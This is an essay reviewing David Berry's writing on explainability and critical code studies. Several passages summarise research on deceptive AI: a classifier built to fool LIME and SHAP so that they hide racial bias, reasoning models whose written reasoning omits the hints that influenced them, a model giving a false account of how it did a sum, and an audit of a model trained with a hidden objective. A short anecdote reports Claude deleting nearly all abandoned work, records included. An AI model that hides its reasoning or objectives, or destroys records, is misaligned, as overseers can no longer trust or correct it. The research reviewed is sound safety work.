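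SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of approval and a particular applicant 30%. Taking only his income into account lowers the figure from 60% to 50%, and adding his debt lowers it to 30%. In the other order, his debt lowers it to 45% and his income then lowers it to 30%. Income lowers the figure by 10 points in one order and 15 in the other, an average of 12.5. Debt lowers it by 20 or 15, an average of 17.5. Together, the two averages account for the whole 30-point difference. With many inputs, the software has to estimate these averages.

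Such methods can produce the persuasive explanations that Berry feared. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues built a classifier that decided real cases by race. LIME relies on altered copies of cases, which often look unlike real people, so the classifier could detect the copies and decide them by a harmless feature. LIME's explanations then pointed to that feature. The experiment shows that a company could hide discrimination this way, though not that any company has.

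The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because one that did would make the original unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones. She also disputes, at least for tables of meaningful data, the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used.

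In *Tracing "Toxicity" Through Code*, Berry (2023) quotes Rudin and adopts her distinction between interpretable systems and those that need a second system to explain them. Berry would rather examine code directly than rely on the output of an "explainable" black box, which would leave someone who began with one black box with two. This is a fair description of asking one neural network to explain another, but LIME has a different problem, because its output is a short list of weights that anyone can read but that may be false.

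Berry uses different terms in the two articles. In the companion article, he calls explanations by software "automated explainability" and keeps plain "explainability" for a critical method that people practise. In the essay, he says that interpretability is close to his own idea because it helps people understand models. He contrasts both with observability, Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann's term for the conditions under which outsiders can observe what platforms do. Berry wants to link explainability to critique, and he sets observability aside as an administrative concept for regulators. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, because an observer who can compare thousands of applications could discover the lender with a different threshold for each district, which no single applicant could do.

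### Whether models explain themselves truthfully

Rudin's advice works well for credit scores but is much harder to follow for language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can write an email. These models can also generate fluent explanations of their answers, so it is important to know whether those explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect the process that produced the answer.

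In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed account is not necessarily a faithful one. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may not hold for later models.

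Russell, who had helped propose counterfactuals for automated decisions, co-wrote another 2025 study about them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns, Yang and colleagues asked language models to make predictions from data about people or houses, and then to change the data so that the prediction would change. The models usually succeeded, but made far larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction. A lender using such a model might wrongly tell the woman with €30,000 that she needed €60,000, or that €31,000 would be enough. An employee could find the right figure by rerunning her application with different incomes instead of asking the model for it.

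Both studies support Berry's suspicion of explanations that technology generates about itself. Other work counts against his statement that these systems are "often difficult if not impossible to understand". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum roughly while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They could tell that this explanation was false because they had evidence of what happened inside the model.

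The researchers got this evidence partly from a second, more readable model built to imitate the first, so Rudin's objection applies to it too. To address this, they changed the original model's internal activity and checked whether its behaviour changed as the copy predicted. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, describes a more practical test. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included analysis of its internal workings. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed.

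## What the humanities could contribute, and how the essay has been used

The auditors who found the hidden objective had training and access that a refused loan applicant lacks. Berry wants to narrow this kind of gap by improving the public's ability to question software, and he thinks humanities scholars are well placed to help. He ends the essay with a three-stage programme for the digital humanities, in which scholars would first use explainability as a critical concept, then create new tools, and finally develop "a critique of computational reason".

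The essay attempts the first stage. If a bank says its model treats everyone alike, a critic can ask it to explain particular refusals and compare the answers with the claim. Berry says almost nothing about what the new tools would do. The third stage is a critique of what he calls the "cult of data-ism", the belief that enough data make theory unnecessary. His example is a 2008 article by the journalist Chris Anderson, who wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Such a critique would presumably have to show where calculation stops being a good guide, but the essay doesn't do this.

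Berry proposes tool criticism and wider public literacy about automated systems. A tool critic would, for example, tell a historian counting mentions of cholera in old newspapers to check how often the scanning software misreads the type. Berry says in a footnote that digital humanists suit this work because they know technical systems and are used to questions of interpretation. That is a fair account of the critics, but the essay doesn't say what the public would have to learn or from whom.

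### Explanatory publics

Berry's earlier *Explanatory Publics* (2021) gives the public a bigger part. It describes citizens who can demand explanations from institutions and of the technology they use, and who can discuss and challenge the explanations they receive. Berry argues that a state is democratic only if it ensures its citizens can develop this capacity, which makes explanation a matter for schools as well as courts.

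The chapter shares many passages with the essay but includes a position that Berry later left out. He argues that understanding the explanatory process would do more for democratic politics than an explanatory product such as a diagram or a list of counterfactuals. A public should be able to "walk" through a contested decision, following its steps and judging the values behind them. His example is a reported Mercedes-Benz proposal to program self-driving cars to save their occupants even if more pedestrians died. People who followed such a decision step by step could leave detecting pedestrians to engineers and still object to the rule that puts occupants first.

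This partly explains what a right to the process might involve. But Berry now uses "process" to mean the sequence of steps the computer took, whereas Bromberger meant the act of explaining something to someone. A record of those steps is still a product, and a person can fail to understand it just as she can fail to understand a letter. The car example also works only if someone wrote the ranking down as a rule. In a car that learned to drive from examples, there might be no such step to follow.

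Berry's own experience suggests another limit. In January 2020 he tried to opt out of data collection on the Huffington Post's website, and it took him three hours. The site named 29 companies, and the entry for Google's advertising service led to another 163, in an order Berry believes was deliberately confusing. Berry studies software for a living and could still do little with all this information. A rule against such lists might have helped him, but more education would not have helped much.

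### Following "toxicity" through the code

In the companion article, Berry gives an example of a critical reading of software. He examines a notebook (a web document that mixes text with runnable code) that uses Google's What-If Tool to compare two neural networks that score comments for "toxicity". The networks come from a project that Jigsaw, a Google unit working on threats to open societies, ran with a Google team that deals with online abuse. Berry starts from the word "toxic" in the notebook and traces it through the underlying datasets, files and documentation.

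| Where the word appears | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments loaded by the notebook | Whether a crowd worker scored the comment below zero | 0 or 1 |
| Output of Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service | How likely readers are to perceive the comment as toxic | Between 0 and 1 |
| Labels used to train Perspective | The share of raters who called the comment toxic | 0.6 if 6 of 10 did |

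The notebook loads a file of more than 100,000 comments from discussions on English Wikipedia. Crowd workers had rated each comment on a scale. The label is 1 for every score below zero and 0 for all others, so a slightly toxic comment and a vicious one get the same label. Berry finds no definition of toxicity until he reaches Perspective's documentation, which describes a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

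The same documentation warns that a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7. This is because Jigsaw made the training labels by asking three to ten raters whether each comment was toxic and taking the share who said yes, which doesn't record how strongly they objected. Suppose ten people rate two invented comments. Nine call "What a stupid edit" toxic, but only seven notice the threat in a polite message that hints at knowing where another user lives. The insult gets 0.9 and the threat 0.7, although most people would consider the threat far worse.

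The varying number of raters causes a further problem, which Berry mentions but doesn't work out. If two of three raters call a comment toxic, it gets 0.67, which is higher than the 0.6 it would get from six of ten. Small groups are also more likely to produce extreme labels. If exactly half of all readers would call a comment toxic, three randomly chosen raters will all do so one time in eight, and ten raters about one time in a thousand. Berry could not find the number of raters per comment in the data, so a user can't tell whether a 1.0 reflects broad agreement or chance agreement among a few raters.

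Berry mistakenly writes that a machine-learning model produced most of the toxicity values in the Wikipedia file. According to the description he quotes, several people labelled each comment. He also treats Perspective's score as the share of raters who found a comment toxic. That is true of the training labels, but no rater has read a newly submitted comment, so its score is the network's estimate of what raters would say.

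Berry's main finding still holds after these corrections. Jigsaw chose the word "toxicity" partly because annotators found it easy to agree on. The word then became a label and a probability, and with each step it looked more like a scientific measurement. Jigsaw later wrote that toxicity is "pervasive online", and supported a claim about who suffers most from it by citing an Anti-Defamation League survey that had asked about hate and harassment instead. Someone who saw only the score would have no reason to suspect any of this. A post-hoc explanation of one score would not reveal it either, because such methods treat the label as given.

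Berry's reading cannot explain why a network gave a particular sentence its score. He names the files that contain the two networks and describes in general terms how networks of this type work, but he doesn't look inside them. Jessamyn West exposed the best-known fault in Perspective without access to the code, by comparing the scores of different sentences. In 2017 she submitted 14 sentences and found that "I am a man" scored lowest and "I am a gay black woman" highest. Jigsaw explained that words for frequently targeted groups appeared mostly in abusive comments in its training data, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. The What-If Tool lets users run a similar test by changing an input slightly and checking the classification, but Berry read the notebook without doing this.

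Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after 31 December because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. After that, nobody will be able to repeat West's test on it, and Berry's article will have some value as a record of how the measure worked. There may be more such work for critical code studies as other services close.

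### Looking at what a model has learned

Dobson's article *Interpretable Outputs* (2021), which Berry cites alongside his own essay, comes closer to the missing part. Dobson argues that humanities scholars should consider more than accuracy when choosing a model. They should also be able to inspect which features of a text it used and how much weight it gave them, because a reader needs that evidence to judge an interpretation.

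Berry shows how much a scholar's ability to explain a classifier's results can depend on a routine technical choice. Before a program can classify texts, it has to turn them into a table of word counts. One common tool keeps a list that links each column to its word. Another saves memory by discarding the list, and two different words can occasionally share a column. Both tables can be used to train a classifier, but only the first lets a scholar check which words mattered.

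Dobson tested this by having a program sort early English texts into ballads, prayers and songs. It was right 92.3% of the time. But only 116 of the 2,000 test texts were ballads, and the program correctly identified just 41% of them. When Dobson listed the words that counted most towards "ballad", the first was "pdf". He had failed to remove comments in the files that marked the pages of scanned documents, and these comments were more common in the ballads. A second algorithm was slightly more accurate overall, at 94%, and relied on quite different words.

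"Pdf" in the ballads and "gay" in West's sentence caused the same kind of error, because in each case the model had picked up a word that happened to go with a category in its training data. Dobson could find the fault by reading a list of word weights, because his program gave each word a single weight. Perspective's networks combine words through several layers, so they have no such list. Dobson's criteria are therefore a good rule for scholars who can choose their model, but less useful to people affected by a model that a company chose.

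In *Explainability and transparency in the realm of digital humanities* (2023), Hassan El-Hajj, Oliver Eberle and colleagues apply XAI methods to neural networks that analyse early modern astronomy textbooks. Such methods can mark the parts of a page that most affected a result. If a network rates two printed tables as similar, a historian can check whether it compared the numbers or just the ruled lines around them.

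Berry's programme lacks a working tool whose users can judge its explanations, and El-Hajj, Eberle and colleagues supply one. A historian of astronomy knows what would make two tables related and can go back to the books if the highlighted marks look wrong, whereas a loan applicant has no comparable source to check. The highlighting is also a post-hoc explanation, so it may misdescribe the network. And the historians use it to get more reliable results from AI, not to question whether a bank or a platform should use AI at all. Their work therefore does part of what Berry's second stage calls for, but it does not share the political aims that led him to propose that stage.

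### Who has taken up the essay

Neither project responds to Berry. Dobson's article came out two years before the essay, and El-Hajj, Eberle and colleagues were working on a problem of their own. *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023), by Leonardo Impett and Fabian Offert, cites the essay in a footnote as further reading on the critical study of machine vision, which it describes as a challenge for the humanities. The footnote gives the wrong journal, Digital Scholarship in the Humanities, and doesn't discuss Berry's argument. No sustained reply has come to light, though one could easily exist in a book or a less accessible journal. On this evidence, the essay has directed readers to a topic, but there is little reason to credit it with starting a debate.

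### From readable code to learned weights

Berry has since built a tool himself, the Critical Code Studies Workbench, a web application where scholars can annotate particular lines of source code and discuss them together. He says in *Vibe Decoding*, a blog post from February 2026, that he made it in eighteen days. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the program's 15,116 lines. The samples include the code of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, and of the Apollo 11 guidance computer.

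The application can also use AI to suggest annotations, which led a colleague, Erika Fulop, to ask whether such help contradicts the purpose of critical reflection. Within hours, Berry added a switch that turns the AI off. He also put the instructions that guide the AI's reading, a digest of more than fifteen books and articles, into a plain text file that users can open and rewrite. The exchange was good tool criticism, but it has the same limit as the "toxicity" study, since a user can read the instructions without learning how the model turned them into a particular suggestion.

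Berry spent days trying to turn the application into a desktop program, gave up, and told Claude to remove the work. Claude deleted nearly all of it, including the records. In the companion article, Berry had valued comments and other leftovers in code as traces of programmers' assumptions and conflicts. If AI systems write more code and delete abandoned work this thoroughly, critics who use his method will have fewer such traces to read.

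Berry calls this way of working "productive augmentation", in which the scholar keeps the critical judgement and the machine does the implementation. He contrasts it with "cognitive delegation", citing his work on AI sprints for the distinction. *AI Sprints* (2025) presents these sprints as a critical method for collaboration between people and AI. The distinction resembles the contrast between augmentation and automation that he drew in Paris and dropped from the essay. The change seems an improvement, because the new distinction allows for software that helps people think.

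His posts on language models are harder to reconcile with the 2023 programme. In *The Vector Medium*, Berry (2026) recalls his earlier view of code as a "super-medium" that absorbed older media, then treats AI as a different form of storage. Berry (2026) explains the difference in *Vector Theory*. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which fixes its position relative to other words, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned weights. Berry concludes that "there is nothing to read" and calls this opacity "ontological", meaning that it is part of what such a system is and that better methods will not remove it.

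If that is right, the method of the "toxicity" study cannot reach the part of a language model that matters most. A critic could still usefully trace how a company chose its training data or defined "harmful", but not what the weights do. Berry's claim is too strong, however. Anthropic's study of how a model adds two numbers shows that researchers can recover some of what the weights do. Berry replies that such work tends to identify isolated circuits, and that the companies doing it are studying their own product. Both are reasonable objections to relying on it, but the work still explains part of the model. Berry also leaves open whether this research could become a critical practice, which would make little sense if the weights held nothing to find.

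*What is Vector Space?* (Berry, 2026) examines how precisely a model stores its numbers. A common format keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2 it has 128 steps, each about 0.008 wide, so 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1. Berry argues that such rounding can blur political distinctions, such as that between "solidarity" and "compliance", and pull a word towards its most common use. The idea is interesting, but little evidence supports it so far. Rounding in this format changes a number by at most about 0.4%, and a word's position depends on hundreds or thousands of numbers whose errors need not all be in the same direction. Berry accepts that the training data and the training objective do more to blur such concepts.

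Readers can at least test the idea with Vector Lab, a set of tools for examining claims from these posts. One of its programs runs the same input through an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at different levels of precision. If Berry is right, "solidarity" and "compliance" should become harder to tell apart as the precision falls, and faster than less contested pairs of words do. According to the project's description, users can read weights and internal activity "at every layer", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nothing to read. The tools are also closer to the essay's second stage than anything in the essay is, although the programs for looking inside a single model are still early versions.

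Explainability has mostly dropped out of this later work. Neither *Vector Theory* nor *Vibe Decoding* lists the essay in its bibliography. Berry still worries that software weakens thinking, and he wants people to be able to trace claims to their sources and hold systems to account. But the essay began with a person who receives a decision and asks for the reasons, and she has largely disappeared. Measuring the distance between two words in a model may one day help someone explain a refusal to her, but Berry has not yet said how.
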